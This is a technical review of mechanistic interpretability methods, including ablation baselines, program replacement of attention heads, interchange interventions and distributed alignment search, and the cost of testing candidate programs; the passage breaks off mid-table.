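Later studies have found the same sensitivity in some cases but not in others. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) identified circuits using substitutes from altered prompts, then tested them with mean ablation. Accuracy on one task fell to 0.00 for circuits in two models but was still 0.92 in a third. This pattern was consistent with sensitivity increasing as more of the network is ablated. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples to add one to every sum. Disabling the heads responsible restored ordinary addition in 100% of cases, whether the method was zero ablation, mean ablation or a substitute specific to each input. The choice of ablation method may matter little when a few heads do one clear job.

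Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also report that their conclusions under zero ablation hold under mean ablation. As a further control, they ablated random sets of components of the same size and types as each circuit, because removing any large part of a network does some harm. Most of their circuits passed this test. But when the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP layers, ablating one task's circuit damaged performance on another task about as much as ablating the other task's own circuit did. Showing that a head matters is therefore only weak evidence about which job it does.

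Networks can also compensate for a missing head. Some heads act as backups that take over when another head stops working, so disabling either one alone seems harmless. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find the known backup heads in GPT-2 small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one separately scored 0.60 with zeros as the substitute and 0.75 with means. Ranking them by ablating heads together scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four substitutes tested. This suggests that experimental design can matter more than the choice of substitute. Where no design settles the matter, researchers can report several ablations side by side, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does.

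### What happened when programs replaced heads

In their abstract, Hayes and colleagues report an average perplexity increase "as low as" 16% across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-3B when programs replace 25% of the heads. They also ran two perplexity controls that replaced the same heads in the same order.

In the first, the researchers had a language model sort the programs into six categories, such as those that attend to the first token and those based on grammar, and then gave each head a random program from a category other than that of its own program. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads replaced, which is 7 to 14 heads in GPT-2.

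The large contrast with 16% is weaker evidence for the programs than it looks. Hayes and colleagues believe that the heads at the top of their list mostly attend to sinks. A program of the wrong kind moves their weight to tokens with much larger value vectors, so a head that added very little now adds a large, irrelevant vector. This is another case of spoofing, and the damage shows only that a bad pattern can wreck a network, which would be true even if the head originally did nothing useful.

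The categories are also less distinct than their names imply. Hayes and colleagues checked whether the average patterns of different categories overlapped by less than an IoU of 0.4, and the check failed in all three models. Overlap can't explain the 1,000% figure, since it would make some of the wrong programs nearly right and so reduce the damage. But because of the overlap, the result can't be attributed to the programs having the wrong function.

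The second control, zero ablation, did far less harm than the wrong programs. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, it still did more harm than the right programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, zero ablation and the right programs were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced, so the 25% in the headline result is roughly where the programs begin to do less harm than zero ablation in that model.

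Results on the multiple-choice questions are similar. Hayes and colleagues compared replacing heads with programs to pruning, which deletes the same heads in the same order. Accuracy is nearly identical under the two methods up to about half of the heads in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Beyond that, accuracy is higher with the programs. Some models improved slightly when programs replaced a few heads, which the researchers say may be similar to a pruning effect.

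### Do the programs capture 30 to 40% of heads?

Hayes and colleagues conclude that programs can replace up to 30–40% of all heads without loss of accuracy on the questions, and that their method "can almost completely capture the functional role" of that many heads. They may well be right about accuracy, but the conclusion about functional role doesn't follow from it.

In GPT-2, deleting the heads works as well as replacing them across the whole range from 30 to 40%. Unchanged accuracy there doesn't show that a program has captured a head's role, because an empty program would do equally well. In TinyLlama, the curves for deletion and replacement separate at about a third, so at most the upper part of the range could count as evidence. The claim has the most support in Llama-3.2-3B, where Hayes and colleagues report no comparable overlap.

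The programs do better on perplexity. In GPT-2 they beat zero ablation at every level, so these heads have some effect on its predictions for children's stories, and the programs preserve part of it. The multiple-choice questions are probably not sensitive enough to detect this. Each set has only 200 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right. Accuracy also can't fall much below guessing, so a model that starts only slightly above that has little accuracy to lose. With wrong programs in a quarter of its heads, GPT-2 scored 27% on HellaSwag, where guessing gets 25%, and 53% on COPA, where guessing gets 50%.

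It is unclear, though, how much beating zero ablation counts in the programs' favour, because zero ablation is the harshest of the usual baselines. It removes the head's entire output, while a program replaces only the attention pattern and keeps the head's own value vectors. For example, one program always attends to the first token. In a left-to-right model, that token's value vector doesn't depend on later text, so a head running this program adds the same vector at every position. This is close to ablation with a constant, and by Li and Janson's figures a well-chosen constant can do much less damage than zeros. Many heads in GPT-2 are best matched by programs that attend mainly to the first token, so some of the programs' lead over zero ablation could come from preserving a constant rather than from describing where the head attends.

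Mean ablation would be a fairer control, and so would running the first-token program in every replaced head, but the published experiments include neither. Without them, the best evidence that the programs capture something comes from the heads further down the list, where the programs outperform pruning. The programs fit these heads less well, and Hayes and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy lost at high levels of replacement to these poor fits.

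### Equivalence and replaceability

Even a replacement that beats every control supports only one kind of claim. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out a list of conditions, which they call axioms, that a description of a network should meet. They divide the network into a series of steps and the program into the same number of steps. For each step they need two translations: one turns the network's activations into the program's symbols, and the other turns symbols back into activations. Four of the axioms can be tested on data:

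| | One step at a time | All steps up to a given point |
|---|---|---|
| The internal state matches | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| The final output stays the same | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

The component equivalence test runs the network up to some step, translates its state into symbols, and applies the program's next step. The result should match the translation of the network's own next state. The component replaceability test translates the program's result back into activations, runs the rest of the network, and checks that the final output is unchanged. The prefix versions of these tests use a program that has been running since the original input, so its errors can build up.

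Each axiom has an error rate ε, the share of inputs on which the condition may fail. These errors can add up across steps. If each step fails to match on 5% of inputs, the errors could cover all inputs after 20 steps, so nothing is guaranteed for the whole chain. For replaceability, meeting the condition at each step guarantees nothing about the whole chain without further assumptions.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer they had trained on 2-SAT, a logic problem. Each input is a formula of ten clauses of the form "this or that", and the formula uses up to five variables that can be true or false. The network has to decide whether any assignment of values makes every clause true, and it is right 99.76% of the time. Its decision depends on 34 neurons in the network's second layer, each of which responds to formulas that certain assignments satisfy.

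They wrote two descriptions of these neurons. The simple one gives each neuron a list of assignments and predicts that it will be active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses small decision trees, which can also express that some assignments make a neuron less active. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* gives these error rates, as upper confidence bounds:

| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
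|---|---|---|
| Internal state doesn't match | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final output changes after replacement | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple description does better in the replacement test, even though it matches the neurons less closely. A likely reason is that the last step of the network answers "satisfiable" if any of the neurons is strongly active. If the lists together cover every assignment, the simple description solves the problem perfectly and would disagree with the network only when the network makes a mistake, which is 0.24% of the time. That is close to the measured rate of disagreement. If this is right, the simple description passes the test because it is a good solution to 2-SAT, whether or not the neurons work that way. The same could happen with any network that is good at its task.

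A description can also match a component's internal state and still change the network's answers when it replaces the component. The description of the first layer matched the internal state on every test formula, yet replacing the layer changed up to 4.2% of the final answers. Those changes come from translating symbols back into activations, which replaces the network's varied vectors with standard ones. Translation also affected the results for the neurons. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but had to set active neurons to 2 when they put the descriptions into the network. Without this higher value, replacement changed about 25% of the answers for the decision trees and 13.5% for the simple lists.

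In these terms, the experiments by Hayes and colleagues test replaceability. The closest match is prefix replaceability at a single point in the network, the attention pattern, because their programs start from the raw text rather than from the head's input. IoU is a loose test of equivalence at the same point. But the axioms are based on the number of inputs on which the output changes, whereas perplexity is an average, so a 16% rise could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere or much worse ones in a few places.

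Replaceability can also hold for a bad program if two parts of the network do the same job. Palumbo and colleagues describe a case where a description is wrong about both parts. Replacing either one alone has no effect because the other still supplies the right information. Only replacing both at once would expose the error. Replacing many heads together, as Hayes and colleagues do, gives some protection if the backups are among the heads replaced.

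### What replacement leaves untested

The equivalence axioms can be used to check the steps inside a description because those steps have counterparts in the network. A replacement test of an attention program checks only the program's output. The program and the network receive the same text, and the program's finished pattern replaces the network's. Hayes and colleagues call their replacements interchange interventions, but that term usually refers to a test that combines two different inputs.

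Replacement can't distinguish between programs that return the same output, as with the two programs for adding three digits. Suppose one program finds the main verb of a sentence and puts all the attention on that verb's subject, while another puts it all on the first noun. On any text where both choose the same word, the rest of the network runs identically with either program.

Texts on which the two programs choose different words would show which program fits better, but they wouldn't show that the network ever identifies a main verb. To test that, one has to change only the step that identifies the verb, by giving the program the verb from another sentence and making the corresponding change inside the network.

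## Interchange interventions on the program's variables

Before changing the same step in a program and in a network, an experimenter has to specify where in the network the step takes place. Researchers call this an alignment map. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of network states for each program variable, together with a rule that translates the values of those states into values of the variable. For the network that adds three digits, a map might assign `s`, the sum of the first two digits in program A, to ten particular numbers in the second layer, and translate a certain pattern in those numbers into the value 9.

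The test then needs two inputs, a base and a source. An interchange intervention runs the network on the base while setting one internal state to the value it takes on the source. The experimenter doesn't need to know how the network represents a 9, because they can copy the state from a source whose first two digits add up to 9.

### The test step by step

1. Choose a variable in the program.
2. Name the network state that is supposed to hold it.
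3. Run the program on the source and note the variable's value. Run the program on the base with that value in place of its own, and record the answer.
4. Run the network on the source and copy the state. Run the network on the base with the copied state in place, let the later layers finish, and record the answer.
5. Compare the two answers.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of pairs for which the answers agree:

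IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[ network(b, L ← L(s)) = program(b, V ← V(s)) ]

The sum runs over N pairs of a base b and a source s. L ← L(s) means that location L in the network is set to its value on the source, and V ← V(s) means the same for the program's variable V. The term 1[…] is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

A swap changes the answer only if the later layers use what was swapped. A more obvious test would be to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a + b from the state. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues argue against relying on probes because they can find information that the network never uses, and they construct a small network where this happens.

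### The three-digit example

Suppose the adding network runs program A, and one of its states holds a + b. Someone who believes in program B has to find a place for its variable `t`, which is b + c, and chooses that state. On the base (1, 2, 3), the network and both programs return 6. Here is what happens after two different swaps:

| Source | Network | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 9) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 14 = 15 |
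| (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 11 = 12 |

The first source reveals program B's error. The second tests nothing, since every result is 12. The errors cancel because the last digit is two more than the first in both (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). Geiger and colleagues use this pair to illustrate their method. It shows what a swap does to program A, but it can't provide evidence against program B.

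How often do the errors cancel? Write the base as (a, b, c) and the source as (a′, b′, c′). After the swap, the network returns a′ + b′ + c and program B returns a + b′ + c′. These are equal only when

a′ − c′ = a − c.

If the digits are random, a difference of k comes up in 10 − |k| of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The number of ways in which base and source can have the same difference is therefore

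10² + 2 × (9² + 8² + … + 1²) = 100 + 570 = 670

out of 10,000. So program B has a behavioural accuracy of 100% and an IIA of 6.7%.

Even the 6.7% is no credit to it. If the state had no effect on the answer at all, the network would keep returning a + b + c, and program B would agree whenever b + c = b′ + c′. That also happens in 670 cases out of 10,000. An IIA always needs a comparison of this kind, because some pairs succeed by luck, and with only two possible answers many of them do. (Here the 1,000 inputs make a million pairs, and how many of these a test needs is a question for the section on cost.)

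Program A scores 100% on this state. Fully supporting Program A would also require testing the state that carries c to the final addition.

### Programs that take text and heads that take vectors

The replacement test that Hayes and colleagues call an interchange intervention differs from the test above in four ways:

| | Their replacement | Interchange intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | One text | A base and a source |
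| What goes into the network | The program's finished pattern | The network's own state from the source |
| What changes inside the program | Nothing | One variable |
| What the experimenter compares | The network before and after | The network and the program, both after the swap |

Their programs need some rewriting before anyone can apply the real test to them, because a program goes from text to attention pattern in one run, while the head covers only the last stretch of that route. Take a program that makes the last verb attend to its subject. Split at the point where the head takes over, it looks like this:

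```python
def find_subject(tokens):        # work of the earlier layers
    return parse(tokens).subject_of_last_verb

def last_row(n, subject):        # work of the head
    row = np.zeros(n)
    row[subject] = 1.0
    return row
```

The program now has a variable to swap, the position of the subject. In one example, the base is "The pilot who phoned Kim laughed" and the source is "The pilot phoned and Kim laughed". Both sentences have six words, with "pilot", "Kim" and "laughed" in the same positions, but the pilot laughs in the base and Kim laughs in the source. Swapping the variable moves the program's attention from "pilot" to "Kim".

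In the network, the experimenter picks a state that feeds the head, perhaps part of the vector at "laughed", copies in its value from the source run and checks where the head attends. The state can't be at "pilot", because in a left-to-right model the words "The pilot" produce the same vectors in both sentences. If the attention moves to "Kim", the pair counts as a success. If it stays on "pilot", either the head doesn't depend on a subject marker or the marker is mapped to the wrong state. Since attention patterns are rarely identical, the experimenter has to decide what counts as agreement. The simplest rule is that the same word must get the most attention.

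Without the split, a change in an earlier layer can alter the head's pattern but never the program's, because the text stays the same. For example, one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended from "Ivory" to an "a" where an earlier head had stored information about Zambia. Replacing the state at that "a" with one from a passage about Ivory Coast would presumably weaken the attention. A program that takes only the words would return the same pattern before and after the replacement, so it would be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

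The split doesn't make everything testable. The grammar parser counts as a single step, so a successful swap would show that the network has a state for the parser's result, but not how the network parses. Many of the programs also have no intermediate variable to swap. The previous-token program depends only on positions, which implies that nothing else matters, and checking this requires tests of variables that the program leaves out.

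### Searching for the map

This section has so far taken the location of the state as given. In a real network, researchers have to search for it, so a failed swap may only mean that they looked in the wrong place.

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that computes "p and q", with true as 1 and false as 0. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which is correct on all four inputs. The obvious map puts p in h₁ and q in h₂. Suppose only q is true in the base and both are true in the source. With p taken from the source, the program returns "true". In the network, swapping in the source's h₁ raises it from −0.34 to 0.60, so the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer is "false". This is the only failure among the 16 possible pairs for swaps of p, so a small sample could easily miss it.

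But the program is correct. The hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the experimenter rotates them back, swaps the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, every swap succeeds.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for such rotations automatically. It works like this:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply the vectors at the chosen place by the same rotation matrix.
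2. Copy a few of the rotated coordinates from the source to the base.
3. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the answer with the program's answer after the matching swap, and adjust the matrix by gradient descent to bring them closer.

The network's own weights never change. After many rounds, the experimenter measures the IIA on pairs that the search did not use.

Geiger and colleagues tried distributed alignment search (DAS) on a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. People might solve this by comparing the objects within each pair and then comparing the results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that no assignment of these comparisons to sets of neurons worked perfectly, but that with a rotation of the network's activation space, the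 interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100%.

A perfect score does not establish what a state holds. In a second experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, as "mammal" follows from "dog". DAS found a state with 100% IIA for the variable "the first word implies the second", but Geiger and colleagues could divide that state into one part for each word. The network was storing the pair of words there and apparently had not yet computed the relation between them. They could not divide the corresponding states in the equality network this way.

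The same problem could go unnoticed in the adding network. If a state stored a and b separately, a swap would replace both digits and the answer would be a′ + b′ + c, just as if the state held their sum. Program A would score 100%, even though the network had not added anything yet. Ruling this out requires swapping a on its own.

### A flexible map can do the work itself

The main objection to the whole method is that DAS chooses the rotation that makes the program succeed. If the search can choose from enough maps, one of them may fit whatever the network does.

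Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, turn this into a theorem. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the program's variables in the right order.
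5. The network solves the task.

Given these, and with no limit on the map's complexity, any program for the task has a map that gives it a perfect IIA.

Roughly, the second assumption means that every input produces a distinct hidden state in the layer, so a complicated enough map can recover the input, calculate the program's variable and put it in a coordinate of its own. After the swap, the map has to turn its coordinates back into a hidden state, and the third assumption guarantees that some hidden state leads to the program's answer. Program B could therefore score 100% on a network that runs program A. A layer that contained only a + b and c would prevent this, because b cannot be recovered from a + b. Most real layers retain more information than that. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random initial weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct.

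A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that a search would find it, so they searched for one using a flexible map, a reversible neural network that can bend the space of hidden states as well as rotate it. On a small network trained for the equality task, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the comparisons happen. The flexible map removed that difference by scoring nearly perfectly in all three layers. It still reached more than 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

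The results for language models are worse. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models, on sentences such as one in which Mary gives an apple to John. Their program has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the two largest of the four model sizes learned the task, but with a flexible map, untrained models of every size reached an IIA of 100%.

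A model with random weights has no method for finding the right name, so any resemblance to the program in that result must have come from the map. This case also violates the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

The one exception was a third program for the equality task, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. It stayed at around 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible map was too small for it. If so, the failure reflects the map's limits more than the program's, which is also a problem for the test.

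### Whether limits on the map help

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle made an older version of this argument. They attacked the idea that a physical system runs a program whenever its states can be matched to the program's states, because the claim is trivial if any matching is allowed. Geiger and colleagues answer that a system implements a program only relative to a class of permitted translations. On this view, "This network runs program A" is incomplete until someone specifies the class, such as rotations of layer 2.

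The question then is which class of maps to permit. Most researchers permit only linear maps, such as rotations, partly because later layers can easily use linearly encoded information. Geiger and colleagues add that, when they wrote, nobody had found a pretrained large language model that holds a causal variable in a non-linear form. They also report exceptions in smaller networks. For example, one type of recurrent network, trained to repeat sequences, stores symbols at different magnitudes, which a linear map would miss.

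The experiments give linear maps some support. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only at the end of training, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. The largest flexible map scored nearly perfectly from the start of training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even they learned a little of the task.

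Networks can fail tests that use simple maps. Geiger and colleagues compared two networks trained on a difficult set of logical inferences, a BERT-based one with 88% accuracy and an LSTM (an older kind of network) with 46%. They aligned the program's variables with whole vectors in the network, without any rotation. The BERT-based network partly followed the structure of the logical program, but the LSTM didn't.

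Another reply is to test the map on interventions it wasn't fitted to, but this helps only if they differ enough from the training interventions. The flexible maps did well on ordinary held-out examples, so a random split into training and test pairs doesn't rule them out. But when Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, the IIA was low. The map had learned facts about particular names, which a description of the network's method shouldn't require. For an attention program, a comparable test would use new verbs and new sentence structures.

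Linear maps have their own problem, described in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a language model has one direction in its hidden states that separates male from female subjects, and another that pushes the next verb towards the plural. The two are normally unrelated, but a map can choose the direction halfway between them. If the two directions are at right angles, and a base and a source differ by g in gender and not at all in number, swapping the halfway coordinate moves the base by g/2 along each direction, which includes a push towards the plural. Swapping the coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man therefore makes "are" more likely.

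They found such a map in Pythia-1B. Taken at face value, it supports a program that uses plural verbs for women, although no competent model of English works that way. A pure rotation only partly worked, so they also allowed a linear adjustment to two coordinates. They prove that rotations can also produce the effect, under stricter conditions.

The plural-for-women program does little harm because nobody would have proposed it. The addition case is more troubling, because it is reasonable to suspect that Llama-3.1-8B has some state that records whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. Rotations don't find such a state. The slightly more flexible linear map does find something, and swapping it changes the tens digit as it would in the program. But when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with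 about 99.1% after deleting two random dimensions. With random digits, 45% of additions need a carry, so a model that had lost this information should do far worse. Sutter and colleagues caution that networks can compensate for deletions, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't rely on those dimensions to carry.

Researchers disagree about how to classify such cases. According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and others argued in 2024 that a swap is misleading if it relies on a direction that has no effect on the output. Wu and others replied that a genuine representation can also lie partly along such directions. Sutter and colleagues instead ask whether the two directions are related in the model's normal operation. This looks like a better criterion, though they concede that it is hard to define in general.

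### Reading a partial score

Most real scores fall between chance and 100%. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where it would be a mistake to read an IIA of 78% as "the program is 78% right".

In one experiment, GPT-2 small was trained to evaluate the formula "(x and y) or z", where each of x, y and z is true half the time, and it was right 99.7% of the time. A deliberately crude hypothesis was then tested, that a certain state in layer 7 already holds the final answer. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was about 0.78.

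In fact the state seems to hold only z. Suppose it does, and work out what the test would give. After the swap, the network has z from the source but "x and y" from the base, while the hypothesis predicts the source's answer. If z is true in the source, which happens half the time, both say "true". If z is false, they agree only when "x and y" has the same value in base and source, and the chance of that is (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 10/16. Altogether,

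1/2 + 1/2 × 10/16 = 81%,

which is close to the measured score. A state with no effect at all would get 53%. So a score about halfway between chance and perfection came from a state that holds a different variable.

Li and colleagues found this by checking which inputs the swaps worked for. They link two inputs if the swap succeeds in both directions, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Here the group consisted mainly of inputs where x and y are not both true, so the answer is z. This pointed to "x and y" as a missing variable, and a search for it found a state with a nearly perfect IIA. They conclude that the network follows "(x and y) or z" rather than "(x or z) and (y or z)". The two formulas give the same answer on every input, which is the same problem as with programs A and B.

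A group selected because the swaps succeed will have a high IIA, so Li and colleagues also train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it. They did this for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which answered questions, such as who filled a cup, about a list of ten short statements. The hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and then looks up the answer there. Only 24% of pairs were linked. The hypothesis worked for the first three statements and the last one and mostly failed for those in between, which is more useful to know than an average. The IIA was 90% on inputs selected by a classifier that used only position, and 98% on inputs selected by one that used the model's internal features.

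High scores within a group can also be uninformative. Li and colleagues tested a state in Llama-3.1-8B that was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was around 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping one English-speaking city for another shouldn't change the language, so a state with no information about language would also score well. Li and colleagues conclude that the state doesn't represent language in general. Before trusting a group's score, one should check that the variable takes different values within the group.

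### Only the final answer counts

Geiger and colleagues call a program a correct abstraction of a network if, after any permitted intervention, translating the network's whole state gives the program's whole state, including every intermediate variable. IIA is based on this definition but is less strict, because it compares only the final outputs.

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, complain that the measure therefore never inspects the program's inner workings. A sum of four digits shows what can slip through:

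```python
def program_c(a, b, c, d):
    u = a + b
    v = u + c
    return v + d

def program_d(a, b, c, d):
    u = a + b
    w = c + d
    return u + w
```

Both predict a′ + b′ + c + d for every swap of `u`, so a perfect IIA for `u` supports them equally. To choose between them, one can test `v` or `w`, or swap `u` and check whether the state that supposedly holds `v` changes to match. This last check is the comparison of internal states from the equivalence axioms. Anyone who reports a single IIA for a program with several variables should therefore list the variables tested.

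Since the search for a map needs only the answers, Muratore and Mathis drop the program and have the researcher declare the possible answers and a rule for choosing among them. For a multiple-choice question, the answers are the option labels, and the rule is that after a swap the model should pick the label in the source's position. The researcher doesn't have to specify how the model finds the right option. On a standard benchmark, with the same amount of data and training, this method did about as well as a search that took its answers from a full algorithm.

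That result is a problem for presenting a high IIA as support for a whole program. If a search succeeds equally well without the algorithm, its success can't be evidence for the parts of the algorithm that the rule leaves out.

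## The cost of testing many candidates

Each test described so far checks one program against one component. A search can produce hundreds of programs for a model with hundreds of heads. At that scale, the compute needed for testing determines which programs get a causal test.

### Counting forward passes

The forward pass, one run of the network on one text, is a convenient unit for measuring the compute that testing takes. One example is testing 672 programs, one for each head in Llama-3.2-3B, on 200 texts.

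Scoring by IoU needs only 200 passes. One pass yields the attention patterns of all 672 heads, and comparing them with the programs' patterns doesn't require running the network. In a replacement test, the later layers have to run again for each program in each head. Testing only the best-scoring program for each head takes 672 × 200 = 134,400 passes, or 45 minutes on a machine that processes 50 short texts a second. Testing every program in every head takes 672 × 672 × 200, or about 90 million passes, which would take the same machine three weeks.

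There is good reason to want the larger test, because Hayes and colleagues found that the best-fitting program for a head was one written for another head in 95.8% of cases in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama. Allowing heads to use each other's programs raised the mean IoU from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama. But they matched programs to heads by IoU, so nobody knows how many heads would have received a different program if they had matched them by replacement.

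Interchange interventions require a forward pass with a swapped state for each combination of a program variable, a place in the network that might hold it, and an input pair. With two variables, 28 places (one token position in each layer) and 385 pairs, a single program takes 2 × 28 × 385 = 21,560 passes. Testing one such program per head takes about 14.5 million. These counts assume that the experimenter copies whole vectors. Searching for a rotation at each place, as in DAS, adds forward and backward passes in every round of the search. Alternatively, the experimenter can derive one exact program from the network's weights and prune it, which avoids testing many guesses.

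### How many pairs are enough

The figure of 385 pairs comes from the usual formula for estimating a proportion to within 0.05 with 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

Here p is the true IIA. The number of pairs needed is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 385, and falls to 73 at p = 0.95. The number of possible pairs hardly matters, so 385 would also be enough for the three-digit adder with its million pairs. However, the pairs have to be independent. Twenty texts form 380 ordered pairs, but these carry much less information than 380 pairs of fresh texts, because one unusual text affects 38 of them.

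Most candidates don't need a precise IIA estimate. A candidate with a true IIA of 0.5 agrees with the network ten times in a row with probability 0.5¹⁰, about one in a thousand. If testing stops at the first disagreement, such a candidate uses two pairs on average instead of 385. Program B, which has an IIA of 6.7% on the adding network, would fail on the first pair 93% of the time.

But stopping at the first disagreement also rejects many good programs. A candidate with an IIA of 0.95 passes ten pairs only 60% of the time. A more lenient rule, using 20 pairs and dropping a candidate at its fifth disagreement, keeps 99.7% of candidates with an IIA of 0.95 and 0.6% of those with an IIA of 0.5. In a large search, some of the weaker candidates would still survive, about 24 out of 4,000 with an IIA of 0.5. The survivors therefore need a final test on new pairs. The number of pairs needed depends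 on the measure, and for one metric discussed later, the claim is that 30 interventions can be enough.

Replacement tests can be shortened in a similar way. If replacing the head with the program does far more harm than removing the head over the first 20 texts, the other 180 are unlikely to change the result.

### What searches have cost

Writing the programs is cheap. Hayes and colleagues paid about $150 in fees for fewer than 4,000 candidates, or roughly 4 cents each. The fees covered about 35 million tokens of input to the language model and 3.5 million tokens of output, but not the cost of running the four models under study.

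Hayes and colleagues say that interventions take a lot of compute, so they used IoU as a filter and only tried to replace heads that had a high-scoring program. But their experiments eventually replace every head, so the filter mainly determined which program each head got and the order in which heads were replaced. They also saved passes by replacing heads cumulatively, at ten levels from 5% to 100%. With six sets of 200 questions, this comes to 12,000 questions per model, however many heads the model has. These results therefore measure the effect of replacing groups of heads, not the effect of individual programs.

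A language model can also choose the experiments itself. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 that investigates one component at a time. It looks at attention patterns, copies activations between prompts, revises its hypotheses and writes a description in English. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component and made 6,382 calls altogether. At that rate, investigating each head in Llama-3.2-3B once would take about 9,500 calls. A simpler system, which gave the same language model a fixed batch of results and asked for a description straight away, did about as well, so the extra calls didn't clearly improve the descriptions.

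### What a cheap filter throws away

Filtering by IoU is reasonable on average. Hayes and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between a program's IoU and the rise in perplexity when the program replaces a head. But the filter's mistakes are systematic. In the earlier example of a head that gives the subject a weight of only 0.1, the filter would keep the first-token program and drop the one that finds the subject. Rejected programs get no further test, so the mistake would go unnoticed.

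The heads that the filter keeps are also not a representative sample of the model's heads. Suppose it keeps 200 of the 672 heads, and the programs for 150 of them pass a replacement test with proper controls. The 75% success rate then applies only to heads with high IoU, many of which may be attention sinks that the network barely uses.

The experimenter can correct for this by testing a random sample of the heads the filter rejected. Suppose they draw 60 of the 472 rejected heads and run the same test on the best program for each. If six programs pass the test, the estimated rate for the rejected heads is 10%, or about 47 heads, and the rate for the whole model is (150 + 47) / 672, or 29%. This takes 12,000 extra passes, compared with 94,400 for testing all the rejected heads. If none of the 60 programs pass the test, the experimenter can be 95% confident that the rate among rejected heads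 is below 5%.

A random sample is much better for correcting an average than for finding rare exceptions. There are 451,584 possible pairs of program and head. If one in a thousand of the pairs that the filter rejects is good, it rejects about 450 good pairs. Testing 300 rejected pairs at random would miss all of them 74% of the time, so finding them requires a better filter.

### Attribution patching

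A better filter would account for what the later layers do with the attention, which IoU ignores. Attribution patching does this and takes little more compute than IoU. It uses the gradient to estimate the effect of changing something inside a network. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each internal number went up slightly. A backward pass, which works through the network's arithmetic in reverse, computes these rates all at once.

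Researchers usually use attribution patching to find important components. It approximates activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one prompt into a run on another and needs a separate forward pass for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

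With an attention program, the change is the difference between the program's pattern B and the head's pattern A. If L is the loss, then

estimated change in L = Σ Gᵢⱼ (Bᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ), where Gᵢⱼ = ∂L/∂Aᵢⱼ.

Computing every A and G for 200 texts takes 200 forward and 200 backward passes. Testing all 451,584 combinations of program and head then takes only multiplication and addition. Kramár and colleagues use a product of this form, the change in attention weights times the gradient on those weights, to estimate the effect of changing a head's query.

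Take the head with weights of 0.9 on the first token and 0.1 on the subject again, and suppose that the gradient is 0 for the first token, −2 for the subject and 1 for a wrong token. More attention to the subject would then lower the loss. The five programs compared earlier by IoU come out like this:

| Weight on first token | Weight on the subject | Weight on a wrong token | IoU | Estimated change in loss |
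|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | +0.3 |
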